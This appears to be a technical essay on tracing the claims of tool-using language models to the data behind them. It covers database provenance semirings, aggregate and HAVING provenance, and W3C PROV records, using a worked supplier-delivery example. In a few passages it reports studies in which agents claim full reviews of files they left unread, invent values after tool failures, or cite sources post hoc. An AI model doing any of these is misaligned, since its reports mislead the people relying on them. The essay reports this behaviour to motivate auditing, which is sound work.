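# Fine-grained data lineage for the claims of tool-using language models

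## What it means to trace a claim to its data

Data lineage is the record of which data a result came from and which steps produced it. Database researchers have formal models that trace a query result to individual rows of a table, and scientific workflow systems log each step of a computation with its inputs and outputs. Language models now also query databases, fetch web pages and run code, but they present their results in prose. One paragraph can contain several claims that draw on different data, usually with nothing attached to show which data each claim came from. Fine-grained lineage would give each claim its own record of the data and steps behind it, in a form that a program can check.

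Definitions of "lineage" and "provenance" vary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on managing data for AI systems, uses "lineage" only for the sources, transformations and destinations of a piece of data, and "provenance" for a wider record that also covers ownership, custody and legal rights. Much of the technical work on tracing results uses both words for the narrower record.

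### How a tool-using model works

A language model produces text from its context, which is the text of the developer's instructions, the user's question, and anything added to the conversation since. The model cannot open a database, but it can write a tool call, a structured request that names an outside function and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Outside code executes the request and adds the result, called an observation, to the conversation. The model then uses the longer context to produce either another tool call or a final answer.

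The program that runs this loop is the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness strongly affects what can later be traced. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it controls what input the model receives, which tools the model may call and how observations return. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also checks, after each tool result, whether the context has grown past the threshold for compaction, which shortens older material to make room. The harness usually writes the log too. The stored log of one run, with its messages, tool calls, observations and answer, is the run record.

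A run record can hold everything that went into the model and everything that came out, but it does not show where each assertion came from. *TRACER* (2026), which built a benchmark out of existing run records, had to construct the links between observations and claims because the original records lacked them. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap for operators, who cannot tell which input sentences caused which output sentences when an agent misbehaves.

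When the model writes its answer, all the observations are in its context. The log can show that the harness supplied them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this relation "use" and warn that it implies neither influence nor justification. A lineage record built from use alone would be accurate but almost no help, because it would link every claim to every observation.

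### The supplier example

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent which suppliers delivered late in March, and why. The agent queries the company's database and gets back two small tables.

| Row | Supplier | City |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Acme | Lyon |
| s2 | Borel | Lyon |
| s3 | Cato | Turin |

| Row | Supplier | March delivery |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | Acme | 6 days late |
| d2 | Acme | on time |
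| d3 | Borel | 3 days late |
| d4 | Cato | on time |

The agent also fetches a news page, which reports that a strike closed a port from 2 to 5 March. No supplier appears on the page. The agent's answer makes four claims:

- **C1:** A Lyon supplier delivered late.
- **C2:** The Lyon delays total 9 days.
- **C3:** No Turin supplier delivered late.
- **C4:** The strike caused the delays.

A claim is one checkable assertion, often a sentence or part of one. To be checkable, it has to make sense on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) requires a "standalone proposition", a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is fixed. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" meets this standard, but "He was 25 years old" does not. By the same standard, C1 must include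 "in March" before anyone can test it, and "the delays" in C4 has to become the two late deliveries from Lyon.

### Truth, support and dependence

Three questions about a claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the model depended on that evidence.

Evidence supports a claim if, taken at face value, it justifies the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by asking whether a reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. They deliberately do not assess whether the claim is true, because judging the quality of the source is a separate task. If a clerk entered 6 days for an Acme delivery that was 5 days late, C2 is false but the database still supports it.

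A claim depends on a piece of data if the claim would have been different without it. Dependence is a fact about what happened in the run, whereas support is a relation between two pieces of content. Wang and colleagues point out that a third party can judge support by reading the evidence and the claim, without knowing whether any agent ever retrieved the evidence. Testing for dependence requires an experiment, such as removing the evidence and running the model again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes much the same distinction for people, between the good reasons a person merely has for a belief and the reasons for which the person holds it.

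A model can have supporting evidence in its context without relying on it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The answer would have been the same without the document. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

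A model's statement of its source is not a measurement of what it relied on. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) demonstrated this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Citations followed the planted words for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% of claims on a set drawn from the web. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to the strongest systems.

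*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents may also keep acting when the decisive evidence is withheld. The study claims to capture only observable support, and leaves agents' internal reliance on the evidence to later work.

### What a good record would show for each claim

For C1, two pairs of rows each suffice: s1 with d1, and s2 with d3. A good record lists both pairs and marks them as alternatives. The obvious test for dependence breaks down here. Delete d1 and C1 still holds because of Borel; delete d3 and it still holds because of Acme. Taken one at a time, no row seems to matter. (Philosophers know the problem as overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration is a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone.)

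Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, worked out a repair for databases. A row is a *counterfactual cause* of a result if deleting that row alone removes the result. It is an *actual cause* if it becomes a counterfactual cause once some set of other rows, called a contingency, has gone. With d3 out of the way, everything hangs on d1, so d1 is an actual cause of C1. They also grade causes by responsibility:

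responsibility of a row = 1 / (1 + size of its smallest contingency)

Removing s1, d1, s2 or d3 changes the query's result only if one other row is removed first, so each scores 1/2. The on-time deliveries d2 and d4 score 0. These scores measure how the query's result depends on the data. They don't measure whether the model's sentence depended on that result, which is harder to determine.

For C2, the record should list s1, s2, d1, d2 and d3, and the operation 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. Row d2 adds nothing to the total, but the record should include it so that a reader can see that Acme's second delivery was counted and had no delay. The record also has to establish that d1, d2 and d3 are all the Lyon deliveries. Rashkin and colleagues give a similar example, in which running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader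 who knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

Tracing a sum also depends on where it was computed. If the database added the numbers, the harness can log the query. If the model produced "9" while writing, there is no separate step to log, so the sum has to be recomputed. Recomputing is worth the effort. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about papers written by research agents, cites one study of 114 integrity failures, most of which stemmed from work that the agent never did or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

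C3 is a claim about an absence. Rows s3 and d4 show that Cato is in Turin and delivered on time, but they do not establish C3 on their own. C3 also requires that the database hold no other Turin supplier and no other March delivery from Cato. The record must therefore include the search: the query, the tables and dates it covered, and some evidence that it finished and returned every matching row. Meliou and colleagues treat such cases by asking which missing rows would have changed the outcome. For C3, one such row would be a late delivery from Cato.

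Agents often report on data without reading all of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Between 59% and 96% of the reports on those incomplete runs, depending on the model, either claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. If an agent reports that no deliveries were late, a reader can't tell from that claim alone whether it checked all of them or only half.

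C4, by contrast, depends on the news page but is not supported by it. If the harness hid the page and ran the model again, the model would presumably not make the claim, since nothing else in the run mentions a strike. But neither table contains a port or a route, Acme's other March delivery came on time, and a four-day closure does not by itself explain a six-day delay. To support C4, the run would need something like shipping records that place d1 and d3 at that port during the closure, and some reason to think they would otherwise have arrived on time.

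*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news, uses the term "illusory correlation" for cases where a writer presents a sequence in time as cause and effect without giving a mechanism or comparison. Language models seem prone to this error. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that models are more likely to infer that one statement explains another when the two share vocabulary or concepts, as statements about port strikes and late deliveries do.

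The Stanford Encyclopedia retells an example from Alvin Plantinga with the same structure. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea, scalds a leg and comes to believe that the leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not evidence for it. Wang and colleagues discuss the agent's version and say that when a tool's output changed a decision without justifying the claim, the record should show use and dependence but not support. For C4, a good record would list the page as supplied, depended on, and not supporting the claim. It would list d1 and d3 as support only for the part of the claim that there were delays.

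### Three senses of completeness

People who call a lineage record "complete" may mean any of three things.

**Claim coverage** is the share of claims that have lineage. If the agent's output has records for C1, C2 and C3 but not C4, claim coverage is three out of four. A record should also be able to mark a claim as having no source. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. If the delivery query had failed and the model had written "9 days" anyway, the correct record for C2 would mark it as having no source.

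**Dependence coverage** measures whether the record lists every input that mattered to a claim. A record that lists only s1 and d1 for C1 has enough to support the claim but is incomplete because it omits Borel. A record that lists only the delivery rows for C4 is worse because it omits the page that prompted the claim. Listing all seven rows and the news page under every claim would give full coverage, so the measure means little unless the record also leaves out inputs that did not matter.

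**Record completeness** means that the log contains every event of the run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) splits this further. An audit log might show that the agent called a database but omit the query's arguments and the returned rows, so the log covers the action but no one can reconstruct it. The log can also lack context, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. If the agent first queried February by mistake and then corrected itself, a log of only the successful query would hide that February's rows were also in the model's context when it wrote C2.

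The other two kinds of completeness depend on the log, because nobody can list a page that the harness never recorded. But even a perfect log does not guarantee them, since it records only what was available to the model.

### What a machine can check

"Machine-checkable" also has several meanings. The weakest is that the record is **well formed**. A program confirms that the record parses, that each claim has an entry, and that every row it lists appears in some observation. A record that traces C1 to a delivery d9 fails because no observation contains d9. One that traces C1 to d4, Cato's on-time delivery, passes whether or not d4 supports C1.

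A record is **unaltered** if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against changes in four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained, where a cryptographic fingerprint links each entry to its neighbour so that a later edit breaks the chain; and signed, where an outsider can verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. These protections don't check whether an entry was correct when the harness wrote it, so a wrong entry can still have a valid signature.

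**Reproducible** means that the listed data yields the claim again. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) counts part of the input text as verifiable provenance if the same language model, given the same question and only that part, returns the same or an equivalent answer. Models' own accounts of their sources often fail this test. When Lin and colleagues asked three models, all now well behind the frontier, to pick out the sentences an answer was based on, the selections reproduced the answer in only 53%, 65% and 74% of cases.

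Data that reproduces an answer may still not explain it. Lin and colleagues point out that the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the single number 3 is enough to reproduce it. In the supplier example, a program that searches for the smallest sufficient set of rows would drop d2 from C2, because the total stays at 9 without it. For C3 it could drop every row, because a query for late Turin deliveries also finds none in an empty table.

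The strongest sense is **supporting**, where the check establishes that the evidence justifies the claim. For C1 to C3, a program can come close by turning the claim into a query and running it on the data, provided that the translation is right and the data covers the claim's scope. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, a log does not show whether the evidence supports a claim, so a human or a model has to judge this against a threshold fixed in advance. The check may also have no answer. Nian and colleagues prove that when a program checks a rule against a log and every relevant entry lacks a required field, the result is undecidable. This would happen with C3 if the harness had logged the query without its date range.

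C4 could pass every check but this last one. Its record could list a real page and real rows and carry a valid signature, and the same model could produce the same sentence when rerun on the same inputs. The strike would still have no known connection to Acme or Borel.

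## How databases trace a result to the rows behind it

In the supplier example, the agent fetched two tables and worked out its claims while writing. Suppose it had instead sent the database a query for C1, the claim that a Lyon supplier delivered late in March:

```
SELECT DISTINCT city
FROM suppliers JOIN deliveries USING (supplier)
WHERE city = 'Lyon' AND days_late > 0
```

The query combines three operations. A *join* pairs each supplier with each of its deliveries. A *selection* keeps the pairs from Lyon that have a delay. A *projection* drops every column except the city, and DISTINCT merges the rows that have become identical. (If the company kept its deliveries in two tables, the query would also need a *union* to combine them.) The database returns one row containing the word "Lyon", without naming Acme or Borel.

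### Which rows contributed

One of the first formal models of lineage comes from work on data warehouses, which are databases assembled from copies of other databases. In 2000, Cui, Widom and Wiener defined the lineage of an output row as a set of input rows. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates the definition as three conditions on a single operation. Running the operation on the set must give exactly that output row, every row in the set must help produce it, and the set must be the largest that meets both conditions, so that it omits nothing relevant. For a query with several operations, the definition is applied backwards from the result, one operation at a time.

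For "Lyon" this gives {s1, d1, s2, d3}. Row d2 is not in the set because the selection removed Acme's on-time delivery.

Cui and colleagues' system stored nothing extra for simple queries like this one. When someone asked about an output row, it built a reverse query, which for C1 would repeat the join and the filter but return the full rows instead of just the city. This lazy approach works only while the original data is still there. The eager approach attaches a tag to each input row and carries the tags through the query, so the record of which rows were used remains available after the database changes. This matters when an agent queries a live delivery table, because a clerk may have corrected d1 by the time anyone questions C1.

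The lineage set leaves out how the rows relate. If the purchasing manager learns that d1 was a typing error, the set {s1, d1, s2, d3} does not show whether C1 still holds.

### Which rows suffice

Buneman, Khanna and Tan addressed this in 2001 with why-provenance, which keeps the alternatives apart. Their basic notion is the *witness*, any part of the database that is enough on its own to produce the output row. The supplier database has seven rows and therefore 128 subsets, and 56 of those are witnesses for "Lyon", because they contain s1 with d1, or s2 with d3, or both pairs. Most of them also contain irrelevant rows. Why-provenance lists only the witnesses that correspond to a way the query derives the row:

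{{s1, d1}, {s2, d3}}

Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains a member of this short list, so the list can replace all 56. The manager can also see from the list that C1 holds without d1, because the pair {s2, d3} is still intact.

Making C1 false requires breaking both pairs, for instance by deleting d1 and d3. The pairs also show the previous section's contingencies, in which d1 becomes decisive once s2 or d3 is deleted. Finding the smallest deletion that removes a result is easy with only two pairs, but Buneman and colleagues later showed that it is NP-hard for queries that mix joins with projection or union, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

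Why-provenance depends on how the query is phrased, which is awkward for agents that write their own SQL. Suppose the model joins the deliveries table a second time, asking for suppliers that have a late delivery and also have a delivery. The extra condition is redundant, and the answer is still "Lyon". But the database can now pair Acme's late delivery with either of Acme's two deliveries, so the list gains a third witness, {s1, d1, d2}, which adds the irrelevant d2 to the record.

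Discarding any witness that contains a smaller one fixes this problem. Cheney and colleagues show that the remaining *minimal* witnesses are the same for all equivalent queries that use only selection, projection, join, union and renaming. A program that compares the records of two agent runs should therefore compare minimal witnesses, or it may report a difference in the evidence when only the SQL differs.

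### Where a value came from

Buneman, Khanna and Tan also defined where-provenance, which traces a value to the cells the query copied it from. The word "Lyon" in the result traces to the City cells of s1 and s2. Its where-provenance includes no delivery cells, even though the suppliers count as late because of their deliveries.

So where-provenance can confirm that an answer quoted a value correctly, but it can't show why the row belongs in the result. It also depends on how the query is written. If the query had begun SELECT DISTINCT 'Lyon', the result would be the same, but "Lyon" would be a constant with no source cell. If it had selected the supplier's name, the source of "Acme" would depend on whether the query used the column in the suppliers table or the one in the deliveries table. DBNotes, a system that attaches notes to cells and carries them through queries, has an optional mode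 that collects the source cells under every equivalent form of the query. There are infinitely many such forms, but only a finite number need checking.

Another gap is that the total in C2 has no source cell, because the database computed the 9 instead of copying it. According to ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, a documentation page for software that adds provenance to PostgreSQL, cell-level tracking is off by default because it slows every query.

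### How the rows combined

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) starts from the observation that researchers had separately developed similar calculations for querying databases with uncertain rows, duplicate rows, probabilities and lineage sets. In each case, joins combined the extra information in one way, and unions and projections combined it in another.

Green and colleagues replaced the four calculations with one. Each input row gets a tag, and the operations follow these rules:

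- **Join:** multiply the tags of the two rows it pairs.
- **Union:** add the tags that a row has in the two tables.
- **Projection:** add the tags of all rows that become identical.
- **Selection:** multiply the tag by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails.

Multiplication stands for joint use, where the query needs both rows. Addition stands for alternatives, where either will do. A tag of 0 means that the row is absent. Here are the rules applied to C1:

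| Joined row | Tag after join | Tag after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Acme, Lyon, 6 days late | s1·d1 | s1·d1 |
| Acme, Lyon, on time | s1·d2 | 0 |
| Borel, Lyon, 3 days late | s2·d3 | s2·d3 |
| Cato, Turin, on time | s3·d4 | 0 |

The projection adds the last column and gives "Lyon" the tag

s1·d1 + s2·d3

Green and colleagues call this how-provenance. Each product is one derivation of the result, and the sum lists the derivations.

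The rules work only if the tags form a *commutative semiring*, which is a set with an addition, a multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1. Both operations give the same result in any order and any grouping. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. A semiring need not have subtraction.

These laws come from equivalences between queries. Joining the suppliers to two stacked delivery tables should give the same result as joining them to each table and stacking the results. For the tags to agree, a·(b + c) has to equal a·b + a·c. Green and colleagues prove that a standard list of such equivalences holds for tagged tables if and only if the tags form a commutative semiring. Database engines use these equivalences to rearrange queries to run faster, so without the laws a record could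 change with the engine's choice of plan.

The list leaves out two laws, a + a = a and a·a = a, because they fail in databases that keep duplicates, so polynomials also depend on how the query is written. The query with the redundant second join has the tag s1·d1² + s1·d1·d2 + s2·d3², where the squares mark rows that the query used twice.

Sometimes the extra detail is useful. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) describes a query that builds trips through South America from a table of border crossings. One trip from Argentina to Brazil has the tag a²·c·b, where the exponent shows that the traveller crosses from Argentina into Brazil twice. Why-provenance would keep only the set {a, b, c}. The polynomial shows which rows the result used together, but neither form gives the order of the crossings, since sets and multiplication both ignore order.

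Cheney and colleagues show how to recover the simpler records from the polynomial. Dropping its coefficients and exponents gives why-provenance, and merging the witnesses into one set gives lineage. Neither step can be reversed. Where-provenance can't be recovered this way. In their counterexample, a query swaps two columns that contain the same value. Every semiring gives the result the same tag as before, although each value now comes from a different cell.

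| Record | For C1 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {s1, d1, s2, d3} | which rows suffice |
| Why-provenance | {{s1, d1}, {s2, d3}} | how often the query used a row |
| How-provenance | s1·d1 + s2·d3 | the source cell of each value |
| Where-provenance | City cells of s1 and s2 | why the row is in the result |

### One polynomial, several questions

Green and colleagues developed the method for ORCHESTRA, a system in which databases share data as peers. They wanted to filter shared data by trust and to pass deletions on to everything derived from the deleted rows. Polynomials make both possible without rerunning the query, because they follow no rules beyond the semiring laws. Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the finished polynomial gives the same result as running the query with those values as tags from the start, for any commutative semiring and any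 query built from the operations above.

Setting a deleted row to 0 in the tag shows the effect of **deletion**. Without d1, the tag becomes s1·0 + s2·d3 = s2·d3, so C1 remains, supported only by Borel. Deleting d3 as well makes the tag 0, so "Lyon" disappears from the result.

**Counting** assigns each row the number of copies in the table and uses ordinary arithmetic. With one copy of each row, there are 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 derivations. If the table contained d1 twice, there would be three.

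For **trust**, score each row between 0 and 1. Replace multiplication by the minimum, because a derivation is only as reliable as its weakest row, and addition by the maximum, because the best derivation is enough. These two operations satisfy the semiring laws. Suppose that s1 = 1, d1 = 0.6, s2 = 0.9 and d3 = 0.8. Then

max(min(1, 0.6), min(0.9, 0.8)) = max(0.6, 0.8) = 0.8

The score for C1 is 0.8 and comes from Borel. If the company later withdraws d3, the same polynomial gives 0.6.

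If such scores are probabilities, they cannot be combined with ordinary multiplication and addition, because two derivations can both hold and adding their chances counts that case twice. Here the sum would be 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32, which is too large to be a probability. If the rows are independent, the chance that at least one derivation holds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.888.

When two derivations share a row, their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Cheney and colleagues describe a case from Trio, a database system for uncertain data, in which the tag is t1·t4 + t1·t5 and rows t1, t4 and t5 have probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Treating the derivations as independent would give 0.623. But both need t1, so the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, where 0.8 is the probability that at least one of t4 and t5 is true. Trio gets this right by treating the tag as a logical formula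 and computing the probability that it is true.

The results 0.8 and 0.888 also come from different ways of combining evidence. Under the maximum, a second late supplier changes the result only if its score is higher, whereas under probability it makes C1 more likely. The right choice can't be derived from the algebra, so a lineage record should store the polynomial and let whoever reads it choose the scoring.

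### Keeping a total attached to its rows

Polynomials alone cannot trace C2, the claim that the Lyon delays total 9 days. A tag such as s1·d1 shows whether a row is in the result, but for a total, the record also needs the amount that each row contributed.

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, extended the semiring approach to aggregates, meaning totals, counts, maxima and the like. PGXN's *Aggregation Provenance*, another page of the ProvSQL documentation, explains that their method annotates rows and values at the same time. Each value stays paired with its tag, and the total is a formal sum of the pairs. For C2, with ⊗ joining a tag to its value, the record is

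(s1·d1)⊗6 + (s1·d2)⊗0 + (s2·d3)⊗3

With every tag set to 1, the total is 9. Setting d1 to 0 removes the first term and leaves 3. If d1 were in the table twice, its term would contribute 12 and the total would be 15. A lineage set alone would list the five rows s1, s2, d1, d2 and d3, but would not show how changing one of them affects the total.

In this algebra, a tag attached to 0 days adds nothing to a sum, so a program may simplify the middle term away. This removes row d2, which a good record for C2 should include. A harness should therefore store the unsimplified sum, or keep the lineage set next to the simplified one. Under Cui and colleagues' definition, the lineage of a total includes every row in the group, regardless of how much each row contributed.

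The tags must also record how many times a value occurs. If they only marked rows as present or absent, 1 + 1 would equal 1, and two identical 6-day delays would have the record (1 + 1)⊗6. Distributing gives 1⊗6 + 1⊗6, which is 12, but adding the tags first gives 1⊗6, which is 6. Totals and counts therefore make no sense with such tags, although a maximum does, because the larger of 6 and 6 is still 6. This limitation causes a problem below, because probability calculations need present-or-absent tags.

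### Differences and conditions on totals

C1 answers a *monotone* question, meaning that adding deliveries to the database can never make C1 false. Every query built from joins, unions, selections and projections is monotone. A claim such as "Acme had no late deliveries" is not, because one new row can make it false.

Earlier systems differed in what they recorded when a query subtracted one table from another. Cui and colleagues' definition lists the surviving row together with the entire subtracted table, which can be too many rows to read. Trio lists only the surviving row, so its record doesn't show that the result also depends on the subtracted table having no matching row.

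A later approach adds to the semiring a limited form of subtraction called *monus*, written ⊖. a ⊖ b is the smallest tag that gives at least a when added to b. For counts, it is ordinary subtraction that stops at 0. For present-or-absent tags, it means "a and not b".

With monus, one polynomial no longer serves every purpose. Suppose a query takes the names of the Lyon suppliers and removes every name that has a late delivery. Acme has the tag s1 in the first list and d1 in the second, so its final tag is s1 ⊖ d1. With counts of s1 = 1 and d1 = 1, this is 1 − 1 = 0, and Acme is correctly removed. But for polynomials, monus subtracts the coefficients of matching terms. The polynomial s1 has no d1 term to cancel, so s1 ⊖ d1 is just s1. Substituting s1 = 1 then puts Acme back in the result. A system therefore has to keep the ⊖ in the stored expression and evaluate it only after someone has chosen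 the kind of tag. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) instead records missing facts explicitly, which matters for absences such as C3.

Conditions on totals, such as the claim that the Lyon delays total more than a week, cause a related difficulty. SQL expresses this claim as a HAVING query, which groups rows, computes an aggregate for each group and keeps the groups that pass a test. The total is a formal sum, not a number, until it is known which rows are present, so the database can't compare it with 7. Amsterdamer and colleagues left the comparison in the record as an unevaluated symbol. ProvSQL did the same until recently, so it could display such a condition but couldn't check whether it still held after rows were deleted or compute its probability.

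Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, give the comparison a value. They consider every non-empty subset W of the rows in a group and call it a possible world. Within one world the total is an ordinary number, and the test either passes or fails. The tag for each world states that its rows are present and the others are not:

tag of W = (product of the tags in W) · (1 ⊖ sum of the tags outside W)

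The tag of the result is the sum over all the worlds that pass.

The Lyon group has three joined rows, with delays of 6, 0 and 3 days, and so seven non-empty worlds. Only two of them total more than 7 days: the world with both late deliveries, and the world with all three. With present-or-absent tags, the sum of those two simplifies, because it no longer matters whether the on-time delivery is there. What remains is

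s1·d1·s2·d3

These are the same four rows as for C1, but they are multiplied. Deleting any one of them brings the total down to 6 or 3 and makes the claim false, whereas C1 stays true if any single row is deleted. A plain list of the rows named in each tag would be the same for both claims.

The possible-worlds definition also removes the restriction on totals, since each world adds up actual values and the tags no longer need to count. It covers averages too, which the formal sums could not represent directly. Sen and colleagues prove that the definition works with independent probabilities, and that a stored result can be re-evaluated for another kind of tag if the conversion preserves ⊖, addition and multiplication.

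Sen and colleagues' definition for counts can be checked against an older method. That method expresses a condition such as "at least three late deliveries" without any aggregate, by joining the table to itself three times and requiring three distinct rows. Sen and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever the tags satisfy two further laws: 1 + a = 1, and multiplication distributes over ⊖. Present-or-absent tags satisfy both laws. The methods can disagree for other tags, and Sen and colleagues say they simply chose a definition that can be implemented.

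These laws are easy to get wrong. Sen and colleagues corrected published claims that multiplication distributes over ⊖ for polynomials and for why-provenance, and supplied proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean.

The method was tested on 1.6 million objects detected in about 239,000 images, with a query for the images that contained at least k refrigerators. It took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds for every k up to 15. Repeated joins were faster up to k = 4, but took 106 times as long at k = 15. For some HAVING queries, even deciding whether any possible world passes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The method also does not accept aggregates of aggregates, such as the average of several cities' total delays.

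### The assumption behind the guarantees

Every result above assumes that the system knows each operation applied to the data and that each operation obeys algebraic laws. An SQL tool call can meet this assumption because the harness has the text of the query, a join always pairs rows by the same rule, and a system such as ProvSQL can rewrite the query to carry tags along. The guarantee covers how the returned table was derived from the stored rows, but not whether the query was the right one. If the model queried February's deliveries by mistake, the polynomial would still correctly trace the result to those deliveries.

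A language model does not meet the assumption. In the original run, the agent fetched both tables and wrote C1 as prose, with no join that a program could label. The model may have matched Acme with d1 and Borel with d3, or it may have stopped at the first late delivery, and no published rule for how it works determines which. The algebraic laws may not hold either. Stacking two tables in the opposite order never changes the result of a union, but a model may write different claims if the tables in its context are swapped.

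Without rules, the cautious choice is to assume that the model used everything jointly. With n for the news page, every claim would get the tag

s1·s2·s3·d1·d2·d3·d4·n

Deleting Cato's on-time delivery would then reduce the tag of C1 to 0, although C1 has nothing to do with Cato. The alternative is to search for witnesses by running the model on each subset of the inputs. Eight inputs would require 256 runs, and the model might answer differently when given the same subset twice.

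The algebra can therefore cover more of a claim when the agent does more of its work in the database. If the agent had sent the database the query for C1, the polynomial would account for every step up to the word "Lyon", and only the step from that word to the sentence would remain untraced.

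## How workflow systems record what an agent did

Database lineage needs a known rule for every operation, so it cannot trace how a language model writes prose. Workflow systems run computations with many stages, such as a simulation followed by an analysis. They do not need these rules because they treat each stage as a closed box and log only its inputs and outputs. This works for any stage, including a call to a language model, but the record is less detailed than a provenance polynomial.

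### The PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a common vocabulary that lets different systems exchange logs of how data was produced. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a web page. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent".

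Most records need only four relations:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(a, e) | activity a began to use entity e |
| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | activity a finished producing entity e |
| wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) | e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or something built from it |
| wasAssociatedWith(a, g) | agent g had a role in activity a |

Here is the supplier run as a PROV graph, without times and without the model calls that wrote the query and chose the news page:

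```
used(query, database_v1)
wasGeneratedBy(tables, query)
wasGeneratedBy(page, fetch)
used(writing, question)
used(writing, tables)
used(writing, page)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, writing)
wasDerivedFrom(answer, tables)
wasDerivedFrom(answer, page)
wasAssociatedWith(query, harness)
wasAssociatedWith(fetch, harness)
wasAssociatedWith(writing, model)
```

The "v1" is there because an entity's fixed aspects cannot change. If a clerk corrects d1 after the query, the corrected database is a new entity. A record that named only "the database" would not show which version the agent had read.

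The harness can log ten of these lines by itself, because it ran the tools and assembled the model's context. It can't establish the two wasDerivedFrom lines this way. Moreau and Missier explain that a derivation requires the old entity to have affected the new one in some way, and that using one entity and then generating another does not prove this. Their example is a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV deliberately sets no test for derivation, so the author of a record can assert any derivation. A harness that adds one for every item in the context is guessing that every item affected the model's output.

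### What a validity check can catch

A program can check a PROV record without access to the run. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) defines a valid record as one that describes a consistent history. *An Online Validator for Provenance* (Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides) describes a web service that implements these rules in three stages. It first adds events that the record implies, such as the creation of each entity. It then merges all statements about the same item, and finally checks types and the order of events.

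A harness could easily make mistakes that would fail PROV validation. If a database query times out and the harness logs the retry under the same identifier, one activity has two start times and its records cannot be merged. If the harness stores a tool call and its result as a single item, that item is both an activity and an entity, which PROV forbids.

Impossible orderings are harder to find. Suppose the model drafts an answer, uses the draft to choose a second query, and rewrites the answer from the new tables, but the harness labels both drafts "answer". The record then contains wasDerivedFrom(tables, answer) and wasDerivedFrom(answer, tables). An entity must be created strictly after anything it derives from, so each would have to be older than the other. The checker draws an arrow from each event to the events that cannot come before it, and rejects the record if the arrows form a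 loop in which at least one event must come strictly before the next.

The same record passes the check without those two derivation lines. PROV lets activities overlap, so the query and the writing step could each have used something the other produced. The checker therefore finds this error only if someone has asserted the derivations, which can't be established from any log.

Clock times don't affect whether a record is valid either. A record in which the model used the page at 9:00 and the harness fetched it at 9:05 is valid, because PROV does not assume that clocks on different machines agree. Under the constraints of Cheney and colleagues, an application may report the mismatch but doesn't have to.

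A valid record can also be false. If someone deleted every line about the news page, the record would still be a consistent history, but of an agent that only queried a database. It would stay consistent if they then added an invented page on exchange rates. The validity check is a stricter version of the "well formed" test from the first section, but it can't detect either change, so whether the record is true depends on whoever wrote it.

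### PROV-AGENT

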